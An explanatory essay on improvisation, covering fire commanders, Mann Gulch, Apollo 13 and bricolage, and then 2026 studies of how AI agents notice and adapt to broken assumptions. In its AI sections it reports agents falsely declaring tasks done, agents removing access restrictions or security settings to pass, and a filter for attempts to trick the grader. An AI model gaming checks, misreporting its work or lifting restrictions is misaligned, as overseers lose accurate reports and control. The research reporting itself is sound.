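The usual explanation is that people improvise by recombining familiar parts. One of Klein's commanders arrived at a crashed car whose doors would not open, with the driver unconscious inside. The standard procedure was to prise the metal apart with a hydraulic tool. He noticed that the crash had severed the roof supports, and thought of pushing the roof off and lifting the driver out. He pictured the whole lift at least twice, including the angle of the driver's body and where to support his back, before having his crew do it.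 The method was not standard, though he had once discussed the idea with someone, but it drew on what he already knew about how loose metal moves and how to protect an injured back.

An improviser can therefore trust intuitions about the parts more than intuitions about how they combine. The ladder belt was familiar equipment, but the commander had never put one on a slender person without a coat. If there is time, a group can look for such gaps with what Klein calls a premortem. The members imagine that their plan has ended in disaster, and each spends two minutes writing down why. Because several people mentally simulate the plan, they are unlikely to all overlook the same thing.

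Experience also helps people recognise when it no longer applies, which Kahneman and Klein count as part of real expertise. Another commander led his crew into a burning house and sprayed what looked like the source of the fire. The water had less effect than he expected, and the house was becoming very hot and strangely quiet. He had no idea what was happening, but he ordered everyone out. Within a minute the floor collapsed, because the main fire was in the basement. He attributed his decision to a sixth sense. Klein and colleagues think he noticed that the combination of heat, quiet and the water's weak effect didn't match any other house fire he knew.

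This reply explains improvisation only where enough of the parts are familiar. Experiments with people learning new games suggest that even very general knowledge carries over, but that knowledge was not enough at the pumping station. The officers there did better once they asked someone familiar with the situation.

### Mann Gulch

Thirteen men died in a wildfire at Mann Gulch, Montana, on 5 August 1949, although their foreman had improvised a way to survive it. In *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations*, Weick (1993) drew on Norman Maclean's book *Young Men and Fire* to try to explain why the crew did not follow the foreman.

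The men were smokejumpers, firefighters who parachute into remote places to reach fires while they are small. Fifteen of them jumped that afternoon and met a fire guard working alone. Their radio smashed on landing because its parachute failed to open. The spotters on the plane expected a "10:00 fire", the men's name for one the crew would have under control by ten the next morning. The foreman, Wagner Dodge, was leading them down the gulch towards the safety of the Missouri River when he saw that the fire had crossed the gulch ahead of them.

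Dodge turned the crew round and led them back up the slope. As they left the trees for tall dry grass, the fire sped up because the wind could reach it more easily. Rothermel (1993) reconstructed the race in *Mann Gulch Fire* using mathematical models of fire spread, the survivors' testimony and a dead man's watch.

| Estimated time | What happened | Distance to the fire |
|---|---|---|
| 5:45 | The crew turns back | 140–180 metres |
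| 5:53 | Dodge tells the men to drop their tools | 70–90 metres |
| 5:55 | Dodge lights a second fire | about 45 metres |
| 5:56 | The fire catches the slowest men | none |

The clock times are uncertain, and another watch from the scene had stopped at 5:42, but the main fire was probably less than 30 seconds away when Dodge lit the grass in front of him with a match. He meant to lie down in the burnt patch, where the main fire would have nothing left to burn, and he shouted to the men to join him. One of them reportedly answered, "To hell with that, I'm getting out of here!" None of them stayed with him. Apart from Dodge, the only survivors were Robert Sallee and Walter Rumsey, who climbed to the top of the slope and got through a gap in the rocks.

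A first-person account on Wildfire Today, apparently Dodge's own, describes three gusts of hot air that almost lifted him off the ground. When he stood up at 6:10, he had no burns and his clothes were not scorched. According to the encyclopedia article *Mann Gulch Fire*, he told the official inquiry that he had never heard of anyone lighting such a fire, but that it had just seemed logical. The principle was already familiar to him, though. Firefighters often burn off vegetation to stop a fire from spreading, and Dodge did it to make a place to lie down.

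### Why did nobody follow Dodge?

Weick argues that the crew lost the ability to make sense of what was happening. They had expected a routine fire and kept finding reasons to believe it was one. Dodge, their foreman, had stopped to eat, and one of the men was taking photographs, which suggested the fire wasn't serious. When they could no longer believe that, they had no other explanation for what they were seeing. Only Dodge had seen the fire cross the gulch. The others saw him turn away from the river for no obvious reason, tell them to throw away their tools, and then light a fire in their path.

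The crew's organisation was also breaking down. William Hellman, the second in command, normally walked at the back, where he repeated the foreman's orders and made sure that everyone had understood. That afternoon Dodge sent him ahead with the crew and stayed behind for a while. Hellman had little practice at leading, the men spread out, and nobody at the back was checking that they understood their orders. Weick adds that men without tools may no longer have felt like firefighters with a foreman to obey. He thinks the group disintegrated first and then panicked.

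The broken radio, the spread-out line and the confusing orders are documented, but nobody can know what dropping a shovel meant to a man who died three minutes later. Maclean interviewed the two surviving crew members, Sallee and Rumsey, almost thirty years after the fire. Weick also suggests that they survived partly because they stayed together, which kept their fear under control. But Rothermel records that a third man climbed with them as far as the rocks and died nearby, so staying together was not enough to survive.

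Rothermel's figures point to a simpler explanation. The men near Dodge paused for at most 15 seconds, and in that time they had to understand an idea that was new to all of them and looked like suicide. Four others were probably already too far ahead to hear him. Running was also not an absurd choice, since two men survived by doing it. Weick's account is more useful for the ten minutes before the escape fire, when a crew that understood its situation might have moved faster or climbed sooner.

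*The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations* proposes four things that make a group more resilient. The first is skill at improvising. The second is what Weick calls a virtual role system, in which each member keeps the whole team's roles in mind and can fill one that becomes vacant. The third is an attitude of wisdom, which means people stay aware of how much they may have misunderstood. The fourth is respectful interaction, in which people report honestly and take one another's reports seriously. Armies try to build some of this through shared training.

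Klein's study describes a less deadly example of a lack of trust. During a fire at a plastics factory, a captain on the roof reported that the blaze was getting out of control in a back section the commander couldn't see. The two had not worked together much, and the commander gave the report too little weight. The captain had to climb down and repeat it in person.

### The air filter on Apollo 13

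Apollo 13's crew also depended on an untried idea, but they carried it out without hesitation. After an oxygen tank exploded on the way to the Moon in April 1970, the three astronauts took refuge in the lunar module, a landing craft meant to keep two people alive for about two days, and they needed it for about four. The lunar module did not carry enough of the lithium hydroxide canisters that removed carbon dioxide from the air. The main spacecraft had plenty of canisters, but they were square and the lunar module took round ones.

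Engineers in Houston designed an adapter using only things the crew had on board, including plastic bags, cardboard, spacesuit hoses and tape. They built one and tested it on the ground. Joseph Kerwin, who three years later helped free Skylab's solar wing, then read the instructions to the crew over the radio. The astronauts built their own adapter in about an hour, and the carbon dioxide level soon fell. Although the engineers improvised with the materials, the work was closer to replanning because they had settled the design before the crew began to build.

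Time probably made the biggest difference. Carbon dioxide builds up over hours and an instrument measures it, so the engineers could try something, find a fault and try again. Dodge and anyone who followed him had only one attempt.

Having time also let the engineers test the adapter, which made it easier for the crew to trust them. Like the smokejumpers with the escape fire, the astronauts couldn't check the adapter beforehand, but they knew that people in Houston had built one and that it worked. They had trained with those people for a long time and could ask Kerwin to repeat a step. Dodge was shouting over the noise of a forest fire to men who hardly knew him, and he had no test result to show them.

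Better communication would have helped at Mann Gulch mainly if it had come earlier, because nobody could have explained an escape fire by radio in 15 seconds. Weick mentions that a district ranger, Robert Jansson, was near the river when the fire blew up. If he and the crew had both had working radios, he might have warned them before they walked towards the fire.

Firefighters later reduced the need for this kind of improvisation by preparing ways to survive in advance. Rothermel describes how the 1985 Butte fire in Idaho trapped 73 firefighters in burning forest for an hour or two. Crews had already cleared safety zones larger than football fields. The firefighters had reflective shelters, most had trained to use them, and their leaders stayed in radio contact. Nobody tried to run, and only five needed hospital treatment. Investigators thought that at least 60 would have died without the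 zones and shelters. These crews belonged to a large operation that had been on the fire for some time, whereas Dodge's men had just arrived. Even with such improvements, a fire in Arizona still killed 19 firefighters in 2013. *The collapse of sensemaking at Yarnell Hill* (Parrish, Clark and Holloway, 2020) returned to Weick's analysis after those deaths.

### Making do with what is at hand

The Apollo adapter is a good example of bricolage, a French word for tinkering that the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss used for making do with whatever is at hand. In *Creating Something from Nothing* (2005), Ted Baker and Reed Nelson studied bricolage in 29 small firms that were short of resources, and defined it as making do by applying combinations of the resources at hand to new problems and opportunities.

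One example is a farmer who used mine gas and waste heat, which none of his neighbours would have counted as assets. His land lay above abandoned coal mines full of methane, a dangerous gas that most owners would have treated as a liability. He drilled down to it, adapted an old diesel engine to burn it, and sold the electricity to the local utility. The engine gave off a lot of heat, so he built a greenhouse and grew tomatoes in heated water. Then he added fish to the water.

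Bricolage overlaps with effectuation, but a bricoleur may work alone and toward a fixed goal. The distinctive skill is seeing a thing's properties apart from its intended purpose, as the engineers did when they saw a flight manual as a source of stiff cardboard.

Relying on bricolage can also hold a firm back. Baker and Nelson found that firms which made do in almost everything, from equipment and staff to customers and regulations, tended not to grow. When a repair made from scrap breaks, the person who devised it may have to fix it. Customers who are also friends expect favours, and an owner who is always fixing things has little time to build a routine that other people could run. The firms that grew used bricolage in a few areas, or for a while, and did the rest in the standard way.

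This pattern comes from only 29 firms, so it is suggestive at best. The direction of cause is also unclear, since a firm may make do everywhere because it isn't growing and can't afford anything better. But the advice to replace a makeshift fix once there is time seems sound. NASA did this on Skylab, where the second crew spread the sunshade from Huntsville over Kinzler's parasol.

### Seven capacities

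The cases suggest that good improvisers rely on at least seven capacities, though nobody has tested the list as a whole. Not every emergency calls for all of them, but when one does, small weaknesses in individual capacities compound, as they do in a plan with many steps.

1. Noticing that something is wrong. At the plastics factory, the commander expected the smoke to turn whitish within a minute if his hoses were hitting the source of the fire. It stayed dark, and he began to doubt that he knew where the fire was.

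2. Diagnosing why. Another commander found a fire in an apartment building's laundry chute and sent a hose to the second floor to stop it from above. Then he saw smoke under the roof at the front. He worked out that the fire must have climbed the chute to the fourth floor, hit the ceiling and spread along the hall.

3. Revising the method. The commander at the overpass had intended to pull the woman up. When she began to roll off the support and the ladder crew was ready below, he had his men guide her down instead.

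4. Remembering what was tried. At a chemical plant, a commander used water to cool the storage tanks so that they would not explode, and then foam to smother the fire. Water dilutes foam and makes it useless, so he had to keep track of what his crews had already done and shut off the water first. He later learned that runoff had seeped into the basement next door, where it created a new fire hazard.

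5. Judging what the goal permits. A commander was checking houses near a gas leak and came to an empty one. Breaking in would have been quicker than looking for the owners or a key, but he decided against it because he was worried about how the public saw firefighters. Someone else might reasonably have broken the door down, since the goal alone did not settle how much damage was acceptable.

6. Winning others' cooperation. Dodge noticed the danger, understood it and found a method that worked, all within about ten minutes. He saved only himself because he couldn't get anyone to join him.

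7. Stopping in time. Klein and colleagues found that commanders tended to fight a fire for too long. When a restaurant fire threatened a whole high-rise building, one commander gave up that building and several others, and moved his crews to the alleys, where they had a better chance of holding the fire. One of his own firefighters strongly disagreed and wanted to keep attacking. The commander thought that doing so would have put the entire downtown block at risk.

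## Do AI agents notice that a plan has failed and change it?

Noticing a problem, diagnosing it and revising the method are much easier to study in AI agents than in fire commanders, because nobody can rerun a fire with one detail changed. Researchers can let an agent solve a task, break something its solution relied on, and set the same task again. Singh and colleagues did this with their command-line agents in September 2026.

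### Breaking one assumption

GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, does most of the work of building the tests. It first attempts an ordinary task eight times. If every attempt fails, the researchers' software drops the task. Otherwise, GPT-5.5 reads the attempts and lists the assumptions it made, such as that a folder would accept new files.

Next, GPT-5.5 breaks one of these assumptions, for instance by making the folder read-only, and writes a revised solution. The software confirms that the old solution fails and the revised one passes. GPT-5.5 then attempts the altered task eight times from scratch, with no hint about the change, and must succeed at least once. A final check discards the task if, in any attempt, GPT-5.5 passed without dealing with the change or tried to trick the grader.

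Each surviving task has an original and an altered version. The adaptation gap is an agent's success rate on the originals minus its success rate on the altered versions. To find out how much of the gap comes from not knowing about the change, Singh and colleagues also ran the altered tasks with instructions that stated what had changed but gave no advice. The recovery fraction is the share of the gap that these instructions close. For example, if an agent passes 90% of the originals, 60% of the altered tasks, and 80% of the altered tasks when told what changed, its adaptation gap is 30 percentage points and its recovery fraction is 20/30, or about 67%.

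### How much success do agents lose?

Singh and colleagues tested seven models on 345 pairs of tasks from three collections. Each model attempted each task five times, using the same harness with a limit of 32 turns. The table gives their success rates in percent, first on the original tasks and then on the altered ones.

| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
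| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 → 74.5 | 93.2 → 71.7 | 88.8 → 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 → 61.9 | 65.0 → 39.5 | 75.9 → 46.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 → 74.7 | 83.6 → 58.3 | 73.8 → 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 → 74.2 | 70.2 → 49.3 | 66.0 → 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 → 29.4 | 52.7 → 17.6 | 28.0 → 13.3 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 → 35.5 | 48.3 → 16.6 | 40.0 → 16.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 → 23.6 | 32.4 → 10.3 | 21.1 → 6.9 |
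| Average | 84.1 → 53.4 | 63.6 → 37.6 | 56.2 → 39.8 |

Every model did worse on the altered tasks than on the originals in every collection. GPT-5.5 had the best scores on the originals in each collection, but it still lost about 22 points on each of the first two and 9 on the third.

The gap in points between the original and altered tasks can be misleading because it doesn't show what share of its successes a model lost. On TB-Lite, GPT-5.5 and Mistral-Large-3 have almost the same gap, but GPT-5.5 lost less than a quarter of its successes and Mistral-Large-3 lost more than two-thirds. A model can also score higher on the original tasks and still adapt worse. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini beat Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original tasks but scored about 12 points below both on the altered ones.

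These figures describe what happens once an assumption has broken, but don't measure how often that happens in everyday work. The software discards changes that make no difference, and the researchers then picked a mix of mild and severe ones, so the average gap depends partly on that mix. The changes seem fairly realistic. GPT-5.5, acting as a judge, rated 72% of them as at least recognisable as changes that real computer systems undergo, though it gave only 27 of the 345 the top rating, which meant a well-known fault.

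GPT-5.5 helped build the tests, which probably affects its own score in two opposite ways. The tests include only altered tasks that it solved at least once, which favors it. But the changes target assumptions in its own solutions, which other models might not share, and this could lower its score relative to theirs. The second effect looks small, because the other models also ran into the altered part of the system in more than 90% of their runs. Overall, the tests probably inflate GPT-5.5's score slightly.

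Singh and colleagues did not test people, so it is unclear whether a competent programmer would score above 74.5% with the same 32 turns. Each altered task contains only one change, whereas Skylab's crew had to deal with several at once. If each change independently reduced GPT-5.5's successes by the same proportion as on Endless Terminals, four changes together would leave it with about 35% of them. Real changes can interact, so the true figure could be higher or lower. The GPT-5.5 version in the study dates from April 2026 and the newest model tested from the end of July, so later models may do better.

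### Where the runs go wrong

An agent that fails an altered task may have missed the change, misunderstood it, or understood it but found no way around it. To separate these cases, a judge based on GPT-5.5 labelled every step of the altered Endless Terminals runs. It counted a change as recognised when the agent's written reasoning treated something as unexpected, and as diagnosed when the agent identified the cause well enough to respond. It counted a strategy as revised only if the new method got past the obstacle.

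| Share of runs | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the change | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed it | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised the strategy | 77.5% | 47.1% |
| Passed the task | 74.5% | 35.5% |

xAI's Grok-4.20 recognised the change as often as GPT-5.5 did, but in many runs it did not get past that step. GPT-5.5 usually finished the job once it had recognised a problem. Most of its failures probably came from the fifth of runs in which it never treated anything as unexpected.

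The comparison is not quite fair to Grok-4.20, which ran with reasoning off, while GPT-5.5 ran at high reasoning effort. Reasoning here means text that a model writes to work through a problem before it acts. Raising the effort from low to high increased GPT-5.4-mini's success on altered tasks from 41.5% to 61.9%. But Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 74.2% of the altered tasks with no reasoning, so the setting can't explain all the differences between models.

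Weaker models often repeated an approach that had failed. Grok-4.20 did this, or tried a superficial variation, in 41% of its runs, compared with 10% for GPT-5.5. Some models also gave up too early. Mistral-Large-3 declared the task complete right after a failed or partial step in 31% of its runs, and even GPT-5.5 did so in 14%.

Whether an agent succeeds can depend on how it responds to a first failure, as two runs by GPT-5.4-mini show. The task was to start a server in the background, which agents normally do with a command called nohup. In an altered version of the task, nohup failed to start the server. In one run, the agent read the error log, identified nohup as the obstacle and started the server without it. In the other, it kept trying commands that used nohup and never got a working server. The model could evidently solve the problem, but not reliably.

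Diagnosis seems to matter even when an agent happens to find something that works. GPT-5.5 passed 96% of the time when it revised its strategy after a diagnosis and 68% of the time when it revised without one. For Grok-4.20, the figures were 64% and 20%. Part of the difference may be because changes that are easy to diagnose are also easy to fix.

The experiment with disclosed changes supports the same conclusion. Telling the agent what had changed recovered an average of 71.7% of the gap across the seven models, with individual models ranging from 59% to 82%. An agent given this information doesn't have to notice the change or do most of the diagnosis, and it gets the information before committing to a plan. The remaining gap comes from agents that knew about the change but still could not cope with it.

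### Failures without an error message

A read-only folder produces an error, but other changes let every command run normally and make only the result wrong. In one task the agent had to count how many lines in some log files contained each of the words ERROR, WARNING and INFO. The altered version stored the same text in a different encoding, so ordinary searches found nothing. In one run GPT-5.5 found the zero counts suspicious and repeated the search, but then reported that the words were absent. In another run the smaller GPT-5.4-mini inspected the raw bytes, worked out the encoding and got all three counts right.

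Sometimes the agent doesn't look for the feedback it needs. In another task, which was to build a login service, a hidden setting made the finished program crash on startup. One GPT-5.5 run launched the program, read the error and fixed the problem. A second run checked that the program file existed and declared the work done. It had followed its plan correctly and had no reason to suspect a fault, but starting the program would have revealed one.

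*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) directly compares loud failures, where a tool returns an error message, with silent ones, where the output has the right form but the wrong content, such as a negative number of items in stock. Its benchmark, ToolMaze, gives agents 270 simulated tools for jobs such as looking up the weather or booking flights. Each task needs a chain of tools, and the harder tasks offer several routes to the same result. The researchers make chosen tools fail either loudly or silently, and either temporarily or permanently.

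Agents need to tell temporary failures from permanent ones because repeating a failed action is sometimes right. An agent should try again if a website is briefly overloaded, but look for another source if the page no longer exists. An agent that never retried would also do badly in ToolMaze.

Silent failures, in which tools returned plausible but wrong output, reduced the agents' recovery rate the most, by around 37%. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the agents trusting the output too much. Agents also got stuck in fruitless trial and error on tasks with more complicated routes. Larger models did better, but their recovery improved 3.66 times more slowly with size than their performance on the basic tasks. If that pattern holds, increasing model size alone will make agents much better at ordinary work but only somewhat better at recovering when it goes wrong.

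People also miss silent failures. The fire commander who got his crew out before the floor collapsed had learned from many house fires what effect to expect from water. An agent searching a log could use a similar expectation, such as that a busy server's log should contain at least one INFO line. The example with the zeros suggests that GPT-5.5 had some expectation of this kind but did not act on it.

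### Ignoring the answer

Unexpected information can also help an agent. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted the complete solution to each task where the agent was likely to come across it. On two benchmarks, the solution was in a file called "solution.sh" in the agent's working folder. On the third, AppWorld, agents do everyday jobs such as managing emails and notes. There, the agent could get the solution by running an extra command, described on the help page as one that "returns the complete solution to this task".

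| Benchmark | Runs that came across the solution | Runs that used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software bugs) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld (everyday tasks) | over 90% | under 7% |

The ranges cover gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning with extra training. "Used" is defined broadly to include any command that mentioned the solution, even one that only opened the file to read it. On AppWorld, gpt-oss-120b saw the help page in 97.5% of its runs but called the command in only 0.5%.

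Engländer and colleagues call the missing quality environmental curiosity, meaning the ability to recognise and investigate observations that are unexpected but relevant. But an agent that ignores a file marked "solution" might be behaving well, like a student who finds the answers to an exam and doesn't read them. On SWE-Bench, they also tried a file whose name marked it as the solution to that specific task and as something to read first. The agent opened or used it in only 7% of runs, though many people would have been suspicious of it too.

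To test this explanation, Engländer and colleagues had a language model judge what the agents wrote just after finding a solution they never used. In half of such runs by gpt-oss-120b on Terminal-Bench, the agent did not mention the solution, and in another 45% it mentioned the solution and moved on. Across two models and all three benchmarks, the judge classified no run as rejecting the solution as a trap, and at most 4.9% as preferring the agent's own approach.

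Other results also suggest inattention. With more reasoning, gpt-oss-120b used the Terminal-Bench solution in 37% of runs instead of 11%. The share rose to 53% when the researchers interrupted the agent just as it discovered the solution and asked whether anything it had seen was relevant, and to 95% when they told it to find the file and run it. An agent firmly opposed to using the file should not have changed its behavior so easily, although the instruction to run the file also removed any doubt about permission.

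A model's written reasoning may leave out some of what influences its actions, so the agents may have chosen to leave the file alone without recording that choice. But very few runs show any sign that the agent noticed the file, considered what it might be and decided to leave it. The Terminal-Bench agents also had instructions to investigate every file they found, so they should at least have looked at it. Inattention therefore seems the better explanation, at least for these models. Whether an agent that notices the solution should use it depends on who left it there and what the user wants. A cleaner experiment would plant something the agent was clearly allowed to use, such as a note that a database has moved.

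The terminal-task study has the opposite problem, because it can reward an agent for removing a restriction. Restoring write access to the read-only folder counts as a successful adaptation, but in a real company somebody may have locked the folder deliberately. In another task, an agent passed after deleting a setting that kept the package installer from searching for software online. An administrator might have chosen that setting for security. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can complete a task while doing harm or breaking operational rules. A small adaptation gap therefore doesn't show that an agent can judge what its goal permits, the way the fire commander did when he decided not to break into an empty house.

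### When the new plan is no better

An agent can notice every problem and still fail, because its next plan may be bad. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 307 household tasks whose constraints are hidden at first. An agent asked how to get the wrinkles out of a suit may suggest ironing it, then learn that the house has no iron. It may also learn that the user worries about very hot tools, which rules out a group of other ideas. In the main experiment, each task had about 20 hidden facts about the household and 22 hidden user preferences, and the agent learned of each one only when its plan conflicted with it.

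GPT-5 scored highest of the ten models, with 67.75% of tasks ending in a plan that respected every constraint and that language-model judges considered good enough. Gemini-3.1-Pro scored only 34.5%. In 91% of its runs the final plan broke no constraint, but many of those plans would not have worked. Across the models, the judges gave the lowest marks for effectiveness (whether the steps would achieve the goal) and the next lowest for physical plausibility. Preferences caused more failures than missing tools, perhaps because one preference can exclude many tools.

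Forgetting constraints was only a small part of the problem. When Liu and colleagues added a list of all the known constraints to every turn, the agents broke fewer of them, but accuracy rose by less than 3 points for three of the four models tested this way. Advice on what was wrong with a plan raised accuracy by about 10%, but it also led the agents to break constraints they had previously respected. They seemed to fix the problem raised in the latest message and lose track of the other constraints.

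GPT-5 and GPT-5-Mini, the two most accurate models, also discovered the most new constraints per turn. This may be because they tried more varied plans, and each rejected plan gave them new information. Results from ten models don't prove that variety causes success, but they fit the idea that some actions are worth taking for what they reveal. However, no one carried out these plans. The agents also received prompt, plainly worded feedback about broken constraints, which is much better than the feedback most households provide.

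Feedback is messier on live websites, and agents have to carry out their own plans. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) gave three inexpensive models 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the nearest branch of a video-game shop and setting it as the user's home store. The researchers tested planning, execution and replanning separately, partly by building sound plans from experts' notes and giving them to the agents.

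Even with those plans, the best model, gpt-5-nano, completed only 36.4% of the tasks. It could identify the next step but often could not carry it out on the page in front of it. About a third of its actions changed nothing, and a third of its attempts to go directly to a page led to one that did not exist. In about a tenth of failures, it had repeated the same action more than three times. Stronger models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but the study shows that good judgment about the plan is of limited use to an agent that cannot reliably carry out the steps.

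One round of replanning still helped. When an agent got stuck, Aghzal and colleagues let it either continue from its last successful step or start a new plan. Success rates improved substantially for gpt-5-nano but very little for Gemini Flash 2.5. The new plans matched the experts' plans less closely than the first ones had, but the agents completed more of the steps in them, apparently because they had explored the site and wrote plans that suited what they could do there.

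### Can training close the gap?

Companies train agents largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. If the tasks always behave as expected, training does little to teach the model what to do when they don't. Singh and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download. They trained some copies only on original tasks from Endless Terminals and others on a set that included altered versions, keeping the number of tasks equal, then tested all the copies on new tasks.

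| Training | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Gap in points | Share of success kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29 | 20% |
| Ordinary tasks only | 56.9% | 11.1% | 46 | 20% |
| Half ordinary, half altered, from different tasks | 56.2% | 27.6% | 29 | 49% |
| Both versions of the same tasks | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30 | 49% |
| Both versions, with labelled actions | 64.3% | 37.9% | 26 | 59% |

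Ordinary training made the agent much better at ordinary tasks but only slightly better at altered ones, so the gap between the two grew. Training on altered tasks brought the gap back to about its original size, but the agent now kept half of its success when something changed, compared with a fifth before any training. This training barely reduced its performance on the original tasks.

In the last row of the table, the agent also had to label each command as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. The researchers think that stating the purpose of each action helps the agent diagnose a problem once it has recognised it. Another training method, ECHO, uses only ordinary tasks but also teaches the model to predict what the computer will print next. It reached 26.3% on altered tasks, more than twice the result of ordinary training, although the gap was still 42 points. Learning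 to predict normal output might help the model spot abnormal output, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

Rewarding the agent for behaviour that looks adaptive worked much less well. One scheme gave it extra reward for trying new fixes after a failure, but the share of its commands that failed rose from 17% to 41%, and its success rate on altered tasks dropped to 25.1%. Another rewarded it for checking its work after the last change. The agent checked far more often, but its success rate barely moved, and it formally declared the task finished in only 0.3% of runs.

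The improvement also carried over, but only weakly, to a different collection of tasks called TB-Lite, where success on altered tasks rose from 2.7% with ordinary training to 5.0% with both versions. For a larger model, Qwen3-14B, it rose from 2.9% to 5.5%. Both models were poor at TB-Lite to begin with, so there was little success to preserve. Even on TB-Lite, the same software created the changes for both training and testing, so the agents may partly have learned what kinds of trouble it tends to cause. A stricter test would train agents on one kind of change, such as missing permissions, and test them on another, such as corrupted data.

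Engländer and colleagues had less success training agents to pay attention to their surroundings. None of their three methods, one of which removed files mid-task and later restored them, made agents more likely to use what they found. Narrow training seemed to make the problem worse. A model trained only on AppWorld did better there on a single attempt than one trained on a wider range of tasks, 44% against 35%. But over ten attempts at each task, it used the planted solution at least once on only 27% of the tasks, compared with 42% for the other model, which by then had also solved slightly more tasks.

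## Can AI agents learn an unfamiliar environment as quickly as people?

In the terminal tasks, one thing had changed and the rest of the computer worked as usual. In a completely unfamiliar environment, an agent has to find out how everything works, and sometimes what its goal is. Researchers often study this with new games because they can count every move and compare agents with people who are also playing for the first time.

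### What people bring to a new game

People bring prior knowledge to a new game. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed this with a simple video game, redrawn to remove familiar visual clues while the underlying game stayed the same. A ladder, for example, no longer looked like something to climb. Removing some of these clues raised the time people needed from about two minutes to more than twenty. Very general assumptions mattered a lot, such as that distinct objects are important and that things which look alike behave alike.

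Much of people's speed therefore comes from games resembling the world they already know. A fair comparison with AI agents has to account for the prior knowledge of both, and language models are trained on a great deal of text about games.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games that the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, designed to depend on as little prior knowledge as possible (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can use at most five keys, an undo button and clicks on cells. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The first level is easy and shows the player how the game works, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

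The games' designers left out letters, numbers, pictures of real things and conventions such as green meaning "go". They kept solid objects, simple geometry, gravity, bouncing, and things that seem to pursue goals. The games therefore lack many of the clues that Dubey and colleagues removed, but people can still use the general assumptions that helped them most.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them finished. Its claim that people can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person would finish them all. The median successful attempt took about eight minutes.

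### How the scoring works

An agent's score on each level is (h/a)², where h is the human baseline number of actions and a is the number the agent takes. If the baseline is 20 actions, an agent that takes 40 scores 25%. An agent that takes 100 would score 4%, and the foundation stops it at about that point to save money.

An agent that beats the baseline gets a small bonus. The foundation's text caps the level score at 115%, but its formula caps the ratio h/a at 1.15 and then squares it, which would allow 132%. Either way, no game can count for more than 100%.

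The baseline is roughly the median result among people who completed the level, which is the third-best result if four or five people did. ARC Prize originally used the second-best result. According to its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, that made luck too important, because in at least one level one unlucky choice at the start could prevent a person from finishing in the fewest possible actions.

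Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. An agent that completes all five but takes twice as many actions as people on each scores 25%. One that matches people on the first three and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. An agent that completes every level slowly can therefore score lower than one that never finishes, so the score is not a success rate.

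The score counts only actions in the game, and the agent can think for any length of time between them. A high score therefore means that the agent learned from few moves, though it may still have taken a lot of time and money.

### From half a percent to nearly everything

The official scores come from 55 games that the foundation does not publish. Scores rose enormously within six months.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Score |
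|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

The March score, which reflects the revised human baseline, was close to zero. An agent that completed only the first level of a five-level game, as efficiently as people do, would score 6.7% on that game. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 0.43% for GPT-5.5, although the same model passed about three-quarters of the altered tasks in one of the terminal collections.

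OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has two scores because ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses, which differ in what they let the model remember. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though Sol had used the Standard harness. With that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large improvement.

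According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. It did this with the Provider Adapter at the highest reasoning effort, in a run that scored 98.6%. The 96% figure can't also apply to the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, because beating the median on that many levels would give a far higher score.

Astra used moves efficiently but cost much more per game than the human testers did. The run in which it scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 per game. The foundation paid each tester $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game solved. That is roughly $20 per solved game, though some of the testers' attempts failed.

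### What the agent could remember

The difference between the two harnesses matters because an agent can't build on what it has forgotten. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its earlier moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn.

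It also lost the record of its earlier moves, because the harness dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells and takes at least one character per cell, so the model could see at most 42 grids at a time. People need about 50 actions for one of the later levels in a public game, so even an agent that matched them would no longer see its first moves by the end.

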